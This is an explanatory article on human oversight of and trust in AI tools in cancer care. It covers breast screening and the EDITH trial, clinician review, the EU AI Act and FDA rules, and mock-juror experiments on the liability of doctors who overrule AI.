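# Human oversight and trust in AI for cancer care

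## What oversight, trust and system architecture mean in cancer care

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in cancer care means that people check software's output, correct it and, where necessary, stop it before it harms a patient. Hospitals use AI to mark suspicious areas on scans, sort tissue slides, outline tumours for radiotherapy and summarise records, and researchers are testing it for treatment advice. Adoption is patchy, and *Artificial intelligence in oncology* (Colliver, Parisini and colleagues, 2026) describes current use as mostly narrow diagnostic tasks in screening, pathology, radiology and endoscopy.

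Hospitals commonly promise that a human oversees the AI tools used in cancer care. This may mean that a specialist re-examines every image, or only that a policy document says oversight exists. The difference may affect whether doctors and patients accept AI at all. It is also relevant to which ways of organising a hospital give outsiders reason to believe the promise.

### One patient's path from mammogram to follow-up

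Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offers women aged 50 to 70 a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine each woman's images. This is called double reading, and the English guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), makes it mandatory. Services can choose a "blind" setting that hides the first reader's opinion from the second, although the accompanying paperwork may still reveal it. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel decides whether the woman returns to routine screening or comes to a clinic for more tests. Any reader who wants to recall a woman for more tests must enter a reason in the screening computer system.

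Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose cancer the readers detect. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they correctly do not recall. The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the service calls back for tests. (AI engineers use "recall" to mean sensitivity, which can confuse discussions with clinicians.) In an illustrative group of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, readers with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% find 90 cancers and miss 10. They also call back 495 of the 9,900 women without cancer, so the recall rate is nearly 6%, and only about 15% of the women called back have cancer. In this example, raising specificity by one percentage point would avoid 99 recalls, while raising sensitivity by one point would find one more cancer.

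A second reader raises the detection rate by about 10%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, but without arbitration or consensus the recall rate rises too. Arbitration lowers the recall rate but, as *Breast screening* notes, cannot find additional cancers, because an image that both readers pass as normal does not ordinarily reach the arbitrator. Any later check has the same limit, since it can correct only the cases that a person or system sends to it.

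In breast screening, AI may replace the second reader or determine how many people read an image. EDITH, a British trial planned for 660,000 women, compares both uses with ordinary double reading. According to its ISRCTN register entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the AI in one arm reads after a human reader and checks for cancers that the reader may have missed. In the other arm, the AI scores the image first. A low score sends the image to one reader and a high score sends it to two, and all of these readers can see the AI result. A very high score always leads to arbitration. Recruitment has begun in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

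According to the register entry, at least one human expert will look at every image and at least two will make final decisions about cancer detection. But in the pathway it describes, a mammogram seems to go no further if it has a low AI score and the single reader passes it as normal. The commitment to two experts therefore appears to cover only women whom the reader or the AI has flagged. Most women are not flagged, so only one person may look at their images.

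In this example, the readers recall the woman and a pathologist finds cancer in a needle biopsy. Pathologists will later examine lymph nodes that the surgeon removes for signs that the disease has spread, and AI can screen those slides first. The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* reports that one such tool, tested by Challa and colleagues, had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 41.5%. The tool missed no metastasis in that test, but it flagged more than half of the cancer-free samples, and about seven in ten of its alarms were false. Pathologists easily recognised the causes, such as crushed lymphocytes (damaged immune cells), so the alarms took little effort to check. Checking for missed cancer would take much more work, because a pathologist would have to re-read every slide that the tool cleared and would lose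 much of the time saved.

Her case then goes to a tumour board, where specialists from several fields agree a treatment plan. In Britain this is usually called a multidisciplinary team meeting. *Breast Immunology Network*, a proposal for organising breast care in Italy, gives a fair picture of how a board should work. A breast surgeon, a radiologist, a radiation oncologist, a medical oncologist, a pathologist and specialist nurses meet weekly. They review each case before and after surgery, file a digital report, and assign the patient a case manager who follows her through treatment. Actual boards can lack some of these specialists. At the hospital in *Breast Cancer Multi‐Disciplinary Team Meetings in a Resource‐Constrained System*, 16 to 25 people attend, but staff shortages keep the radiologists away. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Royal colleges call for reform of ‘inefficient’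 cancer treatment decision-making* (2025) urges the government to change how these teams work.

An AI system could suggest a treatment before the tumour board meets, for members to compare with their own view. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* (Lukac, Putz and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot with ten patients in which ChatGPT wrongly listed antibody therapy for women whose tumours had too little of the protein HER2 to warrant it. A pathologist or oncologist on the board could recognise that error from the HER2 test result.

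Radiotherapy planning follows surgery. Staff outline the organs that the beam should spare, such as the heart and lungs, then the target, and then calculate a dose plan. AI can draft the outlines and the plan. Lukac and colleagues describe a commercial product that took a minute and a half and needed major correction on only 2% of its organ outlines. They still hold that such outlines always require manual review, because some cases need correcting. The radiation oncologist can redraw an outline before treatment starts.

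Follow-up lasts for years, and much of it happens while the patient is at home. In the scoping review *Applications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Breast Cancer Care Delivery and Education*, which covers care after diagnosis, 26 of 54 studies concerned follow-up and surveillance, and 17 concerned treatment planning. Colliver and colleagues expect wearable monitors and conversational tools that track symptoms. If a patient uses a conversational tool on a Sunday evening, no clinician reads its answer first. A nurse may review the conversation on Monday, or only if the software flags it.

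### Explicit oversight and the bare statement of responsibility

Oversight is explicit when someone in a named role reviews AI output at a stated point, has a stated power to change or stop it, and leaves a record. The radiotherapy check qualifies if the hospital's procedure requires the radiation oncologist to review the outlines before dose planning, allows her to redraw or reject them, and records her changes and her approval.

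Much writing on medical AI describes a weaker form of oversight. *Clinical AI in Radiology* says human oversight ensures that "responsibility for the final interpretation remains with the radiologist". Without a detailed protocol, such a statement establishes who must answer for a mistake, but not whether anybody looked at the AI output beforehand or could have changed it. Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of EDITH's leaders, gave a similar assurance to LBC in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, saying that all clinical decisions in the trial will remain with NHS staff, but the trial does have a detailed protocol.

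A check can also have only some of the four parts. Trainee readers in the English programme examine real mammograms and enter their opinions in the system, but the automatic arbitration rules ignore those opinions. The trainee has a role, a moment and a record, but no power over the result. This is sensible for training but would be a poor model for supervising AI. Tumour boards have plenty of power but are often weak on the record. Riner, Alobuia and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Documentation* that no standards exist for documenting what a board recommends.

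### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must review or approve each AI output before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the AI acts and a person monitors it and can intervene. The radiation oncologist who approves every outline is in the loop, and the nurse who reads Sunday's conversation on Monday is on the loop. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, and ask whether staff in on-the-loop arrangements detect errors in time to correct them. Monday may be soon enough for a question about sore skin, but it is too late for a fever during chemotherapy.

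One pathway can contain both arrangements. In EDITH's sorting arm, a human reads every mammogram before the woman gets her result, so a human is in the loop for the reading. But the AI score determines whether one or two readers look at each mammogram, and the register entry doesn't describe anyone approving that allocation image by image, so people are at best on the loop for that step.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance

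Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution when being wrong would cause harm. Reliance is what a person does with an AI output, whatever they say about trusting it.

Suppose a radiologist thinks her department's mammography software raises far too many false alarms. It marks a faint cluster of calcium that she would have judged harmless. She recalls the woman anyway, because the mark stays on file and a missed cancer there would be hard to defend. She relies completely on the software for this decision despite having little trust in it. A questionnaire would therefore class her as a sceptic, even though the department's log would show her agreeing with the software.

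Logs are also ambiguous. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that close agreement between clinicians and an AI may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance, and that light editing of an AI draft may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it carefully. If an oncologist approves fifty sets of organ outlines unchanged, somebody has to examine the outlines to know which it was.

Acceptance is willingness to use an AI tool, or to be cared for with it, whether stated in a survey or shown in practice. It can be much higher than trust. Colliver and colleagues surveyed 475 people in the UK, most of them current or former cancer patients. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, yet only about a third were unwilling or unsure about accepting AI assistance in their diagnosis. People may accept a tool they only partly trust because they trust whoever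 is meant to check it.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand, so more trust is not always better. Based on that test, a pathologist using the lymph-node tool described above would have good reason to give weight to its negative results but treat its positive results as little more than prompts to look. She should also be more cautious when the laboratory changes its stain or scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes trust as a relation between clinicians and systems rather than a fixed attribute of the software.

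Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a reader may notice a distortion in the breast tissue but clear the image because the AI score is low. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* pairs automation bias with the opposite error, algorithmic aversion, in which clinicians unduly reject machine advice. Human review does not by itself prevent either error. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* cites experimental evidence that human-in-the-loop designs make people more willing to accept algorithmic recommendations without necessarily making decisions more accurate. If that holds in cancer care, a hospital could gain acceptance for an AI tool by adding human review that catches few errors.

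### Oversight as a property of the whole arrangement

The oversight architecture is the arrangement of software, workflow, roles and committees that determines who checks what, when and with what power. Assessing oversight as a property of this arrangement means asking whether a competent doctor looked, but also what reached her, what the screen showed, how much time she had, and what happened if she objected.

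Changing one part of a screening service moves work to another. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* reports that when researchers tested Google's AI as the second reader of NHS mammograms, it disagreed with the human reader more often than two human readers disagreed with each other, so a third expert had to adjudicate more cases. Using AI this way saves readers' time but takes more of the arbitrators' time, and arbitration is a weaker check when arbitrators are tired or rushed.

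Software design also determines how much power a reviewer really has. Colliver and colleagues outline a tool for recommending breast cancer treatment that first displays the tumour features it has inferred, such as stage and grade. If it has entered grade 1 and the pathology report says grade 2, the oncologist corrects the entry and the recommendation updates. With a tool that shows only "chemotherapy", she has the same legal responsibility but can only accept the advice unchecked or reject it.

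Other parts of the architecture are not visible when a decision is made. English mammography readers must report at least 5,000 cases a year and compare their results annually with those of their peers. EDITH centres begin with a short period in which two experts read as usual and may also consider the AI result, so that staff can check the set-up and get used to the output. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains this period to women and how they can opt out of AI reading. Such arrangements affect whether oversight is credible, meaning that outsiders have reason to believe it would detect a fault and act on it.

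People who agree on all this still disagree about what oversight should mainly rely on. Some would give the final check to the treating clinician, who knows the patient and is responsible for their care. Critics argue that individual clinicians are too short of time and too prone to automation bias to provide this oversight, and that hospitals should relieve them of it. Others base trust in AI on organisational accountability, the duty and practice of justifying one's actions to colleagues and to the institution. Those who take a more technical view would build oversight into the software and workflow, so that checks are hard to skip and errors are easy to see.

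## The view that the treating clinician should be the final check

Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist and senior executive at Tennessee Oncology, says that when AI is used, no high-stakes order should reach a patient until the physician has reviewed it and clicked the button. She explains in *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026) that the order carries her name, licence and professional responsibility. On a conference panel covered in *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says* (Gallagher, 2026), she said she would never let an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks itself, place orders for her.

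Blakely uses AI to write up her consultations, and she checks what colleagues tell her against OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from medical literature. She points out that oncologists rarely work alone, since they consult each other and take cases to tumour boards. Her rule applies only to the last step, when advice from any source is acted on in a patient's care.

### The case for the clinician's authority

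The treating clinician knows things that the software never received. An oncologist may know that her patient lives alone or has stopped taking tablets listed in the record. She may also know that a HER2 result is missing because the laboratory has not reported it yet, so she would not assume it was negative. Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network, who sat on the same panel as Blakely, warned that an AI agent should not treat a biomarker result as negative because it cannot find it.

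Even a complete record can contain conflicting evidence. In *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) point out that databases can classify the same genetic variant differently. Under the standard framework for interpreting variants, a computer prediction counts only as supporting evidence, while strong evidence of a variant's biological effect requires a validated laboratory experiment. İlgen and colleagues want AI to help collect the evidence and experts to weigh it.

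Some treatment decisions also depend on values. Suppose chemotherapy would lower a woman's ten-year risk of recurrence from 12% to 9% but might leave her fingers permanently numb. A violinist might refuse it and a retired teacher might accept it, and even with a more accurate prediction, each would still have to weigh the benefit against the risk. The choice is the patient's, and the clinician's authority here comes from helping her make it, which requires someone who can listen and give reasons. Colliver and colleagues argue that an oncologist cannot vouch to her patient for an AI tool's advice if the tool does not show the basis for it.

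Finally, the clinician owes a duty of care to the individual patient, and a regulator can take away her licence if she neglects it. A software company's contract is usually with the hospital, which has a budget and a waiting list to manage. Giving the treating clinician the final say means that someone with a direct duty to the patient reviews the decision before the company's or hospital's interests can affect treatment. It also gives the patient one identifiable person to question, whereas a vendor, a hospital and a regulator might each assume that another had checked.

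These arguments are strongest for treatment. The radiologist who reads a screening mammogram and the pathologist who examines the biopsy have usually never met the woman, so their authority rests on training, licence and duty rather than on knowing her. A clinician's experience can also be narrower than the software's sources. Blakely told the panel about a patient who refused an iron preparation because a chatbot had warned of low blood phosphate, a complication Blakely had never seen in practice. But low phosphate is a documented side effect of some iron infusions. A doctor could still help this patient by explaining how likely and serious the problem is, but not having seen the complication would be a poor reason to dismiss the warning.

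### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers (normally the manufacturers) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

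The provider must also supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance. A mammogram reader might need to know whether the manufacturer tested the software on women with breast implants.
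- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 8 out of 10 could be an estimated probability of cancer or merely the image's rank among other images, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the risk.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
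- (e) Intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a screening service, a safe state would presumably include a way to return to ordinary double reading.

Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a result from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. It does not require a second person to check an AI finding of cancer.

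Item (d) comes closest to the view that the treating clinician should be the final check, but Article 14 does not mention treating clinicians. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers deployers, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and otherwise leaves them free to organise it. A hospital could choose the treating oncologist, a medical physicist or a central monitoring team. Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each output, so a human on the loop could satisfy it if the risks were low enough.

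Together the two articles provide some elements of explicit oversight. They require someone to hold an oversight role and give that person power over the output, but they do not specify when the review must happen. Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, though these may record what the software produced without recording whether anyone examined it.

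Item (b) is also modest, since a tired reader can know about automation bias and still follow the AI. The first three items all depend on what staff know about AI, and the EU has recently relaxed its general duty on training. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

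### When Article 14 will bind AI in medical devices

Article 14 does not yet bind AI in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case. In the meantime, manufacturers must still comply with the EU's existing medical device law. The Act does not govern British hospitals that treat patients in Britain, so it does not determine how EDITH's readers work.

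Under the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing say this applies to the vast majority of such devices, including software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. Some of the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, are not high-risk under the Act. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency are also not high-risk, unless their failure would endanger health.

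Under *Article 111*, the Act covers a high-risk medical device on the market before 2 August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using a mammography tool from 2027 that never had to meet Article 14. For public hospitals, whether the 2030 deadline applies may depend on whether the law counts them as public authorities.

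The requirements may also change before they apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new provision that allows the Commission to limit certain duties where device law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. The provisions it may limit include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers would remain.

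A separate proposal to revise medical device law would go further. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that it would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements no longer apply to them directly. Articles 14 and 26 would then no longer be direct obligations. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, members want to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules suited to AI devices. They also want health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices, so human oversight might remain in device law even if Article 14 no longer applied.

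### The American test of independent review

In American law, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether the government regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not assess it before sale. The software must meet four conditions:

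- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from other measuring systems.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient data or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review independently the basis of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

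The condition on images excludes much of the AI now used in cancer care, including software that reads mammograms, sorts tissue slides or outlines organs on scans. These products remain medical devices however clearly they show the basis for their results. The treatment tool that Colliver and colleagues outline would also fail this condition, although it shows its reasoning, because it analyses pathology and radiology images. Chatbots for patients do not qualify because their users are not professionals. A program that compares a typed-in stage, grade and receptor status with a published guideline and shows the relevant passages could qualify.

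The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how makers can meet the review condition. They should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation, and point out missing patient information. The revision relaxed one part of the 2022 version, and the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify, because a professional may not have time to review its reasoning.

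European law requires human oversight as well as an outside assessment of the product. For exempt software in the United States, the clinician's opportunity to review replaces the FDA's assessment, so more depends on the clinician. Yet the test for exemption concerns the software's design and its maker's intentions. The maker does not have to show that oncologists read the supporting passages, or that reading them helps oncologists recognise bad advice.

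### The World Health Organization and the European Society for Medical Oncology

The World Health Organization (WHO) also holds that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions, although its guidance has no legal force. This is part of protecting human autonomy, the first of six principles in its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021). The principle covers patients' choices as well as doctors' judgement. The same guidance calls for patients and clinicians to help evaluate AI during its development and use, so it does not leave oversight only to the treating clinician. In 2024 the WHO warned that general-purpose AI models could lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed.

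The European Society for Medical Oncology published ELCAP, its guidance on using large language models in clinical practice, in 2025. ELCAP recommends different oversight for different uses. Tools for patients, such as symptom chatbots, should operate within supervised care and have clear routes for passing problems to staff. Tools for professionals, such as decision support, need formal validation, openness about their limits and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions. Hospital systems that work in the background, such as those that extract data from records, need institutional governance and continuing tests, and clinicians should know they are running.

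Professionals' tools are the only ones for which ELCAP relies mainly on the clinician who uses them. Its discussion of background systems also raises a problem for Blakely's rule. If software that summarises a patient's record omits her earlier heart failure, the oncologist may review a chemotherapy order carefully and still approve a drug that could damage her heart.

### Deciding, being answerable and catching errors

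The view that the clinician should be the final check often combines three claims: that she should decide, that she should be answerable for the decision, and that she will catch the AI's errors. An order for carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, illustrates the difference. Oncologists often calculate the dose in milligrams with the Calvert formula:

dose = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate + 25)

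Suppose an AI drafts an order with a target of 5 and uses a filtration rate of 90 from an old blood test. It calculates a dose of 5 × 115, or 575 mg. The patient's rate has since fallen to 45, so the correct dose is 5 × 70, or 350 mg. The oncologist sees the right drug and schedule and approves the order. She has made the decision and is answerable for it, but she has not noticed that the dose is 64% too high. A pharmacist who looks up the latest blood test could catch the error without having chosen the treatment or signed the order.

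The rules mainly secure the clinician's power to decide. Once it applies, Article 14 will require systems that a person can override, although the hospital chooses the person. Blakely's rule is stricter, and a practice can enforce it by setting its ordering system to reject any order that a physician has not approved. The American test presupposes that a professional makes the decision and requires only that the software let her examine the advice.

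Doctors are answerable for their orders mainly because of professional licensing and negligence law, which long predate AI. ELCAP applies the same expectation to decisions made with language models. It is less clear how far software makers should share liability, as Blakely acknowledges. Being answerable gives a clinician a reason to check carefully, but it does not ensure that she has the time or a current blood result.

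All these rules and recommendations largely assume that the clinician will catch errors. Article 14 helps the most, because a person who understands the system and can interpret its output is more likely to notice a fault. But it does not specify what share of wrong outputs a reviewer must catch. The American test makes the basis of a recommendation available but does not establish that anyone uses it. Blakely's click guarantees clinicians an opportunity to notice a wrong dose, but how often they take such opportunities has to be measured.

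The ethical case for the clinician's authority would hold even if oncologists proved poor at spotting wrong doses, because patients would still need a doctor who knows them, explains the options and takes responsibility for the treatment. The hospital would have good reason to add a pharmacist's check or an automatic comparison with the latest blood test, but the oncologists' errors would not justify letting the software place the order alone.

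## The view that individual clinicians cannot carry the oversight

Many critics of relying on clinicians as the final check agree that doctors should make treatment decisions, but doubt that a doctor working alone in an ordinary clinic will notice when the software is wrong. They argue that a review protects the patient only if the reviewer is equipped to do it. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026), in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name four conditions: the reviewer must understand the system, have enough time to examine its output, have the authority to dispute its advice, and be able in practice to intervene. The critics add that clinics often fail to meet these conditions, so having a clinician in the loop does not by itself protect the patient.

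### The four conditions of effective review

A radiation oncologist who checks AI-drafted outlines of the heart needs to know where the software tends to fail, perhaps in patients whose anatomy has changed after surgery. She needs time to check every slice of the scan. She also needs the authority to reject an outline, even when the department is running late, and a program that lets her redraw it before anyone calculates the dose. If the outlines reach her only after the first treatment session, she can't use her knowledge or authority to change that session.

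A review needs all four conditions, so many reviews can fall short even when each condition is usually met. If each condition held in 80% of reviews, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41% (0.8⁴). Real gaps probably cluster, since a clinic too busy to review outputs is often too busy to train its staff, so the share would be between 41% and 80%.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the law professor W. Nicholson Price II (2025) cites a growing body of research showing that doctors are poorly prepared to oversee AI. Some of the knowledge they lack is information that nobody gave them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned features of that hospital's physical environment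 instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one score could hardly have discovered this. Price also notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. That figure predates many of today's products, but it shows how little doctors could find out about whether a tool suited their patients.

Time is short almost everywhere. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price said that double-checking takes time that many clinicians simply do not have.

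Formal authority can differ from authority in practice. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, with newborn discharge as its test case, found that staff who recognised or escalated a concern did not necessarily gain control over the final decision. *Redefining intelligence* cites research on predictive policing and criminal justice in which people supervising algorithms often neglected to scrutinise them and rarely exercised their own judgement.

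Hospitals may also mistake a signature for proof that the signer could intervene. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* notes that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the signer could have stopped the process. The reviewers found no report that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

The evidence for the second premise therefore comes largely from general medicine and other fields, with few measurements from cancer clinics. The premise is plausible for an overstretched oncology department, but a well-staffed one might meet all four conditions.

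### The thyroid nodule and the cost of disagreeing

Even a doctor who spots an error may have reasons to let it pass. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, that having clinicians check AI output shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormone disorders, examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

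The consequences depend on what she does and on who is right:

| | She accepts the flag and orders a biopsy | She overrides the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **The nodule is benign** | The patient has an unnecessary needle biopsy, worries about cancer and may have further tests. The doctor can point to the AI result as her reason. | The patient avoids the biopsy but may need reassurance. The doctor spends time documenting and justifying her decision. |
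| **The nodule is cancer** | The patient gets an earlier diagnosis. The doctor has avoided a mistake. | The patient's diagnosis and treatment come late. The doctor has done the same paperwork and may face a lawsuit. |

The doctor's own view is defensible. *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules* (Moorthy, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, and that most of these are tiny, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect survival. Suppose an AI tool flagged 90% of cancers and cleared 80% of benign nodules. Among 1,000 nodules, 100 of which were malignant, it would flag 90 cancers and 180 benign nodules, so two out of three flags would be false alarms.

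Now suppose that the endocrinologist, having seen both the scan and the flag, puts the chance of cancer at 3%, and that a delayed diagnosis does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary biopsy. If the harm of an unnecessary biopsy is 1, the patient's expected harm is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6, from overriding the flag and 0.97 × 1, or 0.97, from accepting it. Overriding is better for the patient as long as the chance of cancer is below about 4.8%.

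But the doctor's own interests favor accepting the AI's recommendation, whatever the probability of cancer. Accepting it has little downside for her whether or not the patient has cancer, while overriding it takes extra time and could lead to a lawsuit. Many doctors would still override it because they put the patient first, despite the extra time and legal risk.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of Society of Breast Imaging members in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It adds that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could later show that the doctor had seen a warning and dismissed it.

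Toro-Tobon and colleagues overstate one part of their case when they write that the FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets a hospital assign oversight to someone other than the treating clinician and does not require approval of every output. Their argument about responsibility depends less on those rules than on whether courts penalise doctors who overrule AI.

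### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and trials take years, so researchers have turned to invented cases. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment. The team randomly assigned participants to five versions, one without AI and four that varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

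In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient was:

- just over 56% when the case did not mention AI
- 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too
- about 33% when the AI had missed it and participants also learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong
- nearly 75% when the AI had found it

The radiologist fared nearly 20 percentage points worse after overruling a correct AI than when working without AI. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right, and he says that knowing its error rates made them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it.

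A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the reading procedure matters. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, that the radiologist had nevertheless seen no bleeding, and that the patient had then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen a bleed. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other he read it first without the AI and then again with it. (This differs from double reading in breast screening, where two people read each image.)

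The procedure changed perceived liability. Of the participants told about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told about two. If the procedure made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 experiments. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the lower figure is close to the result when no AI is involved, so reading twice seems to have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing.

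The experiment cannot show whether jurors gave the radiologist credit for looking twice or for forming an opinion before the AI could influence him. He missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the result is about what protects a radiologist in court and provides little evidence on whether two readings find more bleeds. Two readings would certainly take longer, and Bernstein told AJMC in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice must weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

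An experiment on chemotherapy comes closer to cancer treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, first ran it with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it and analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts commonly leave the verdict to a lay jury.

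Each participant read about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings, rounded, were:

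| Dose that Ella received | AI's advice | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and usual practice, so isolating the AI's effect requires comparing cases in which the patient received the same dose. American adults and German doctors judged the nonstandard dose more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, but German adults' judgments showed no clear difference. For the standard dose, American and German adults rated the doctor more favorably if the AI had agreed, but German doctors' ratings did not differ reliably.

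Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. Price and others had feared that it would deter doctors from following unusual advice. The findings are less reassuring for oversight, because a doctor seems legally safer when she agrees with the software, especially if it recommends standard care. However, the effects are modest, and every average lies above the midpoint of the scale. The findings also come from a single hypothetical case in which harm had already occurred, and the German doctors all came from four academic hospitals.

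These experiments support one half of the thyroid argument, that a doctor who wrongly overrules AI may be held liable. None had participants judge a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered an unnecessary biopsy. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the two radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that when radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI, patients suffer anxiety and undergo additional scans and tests.

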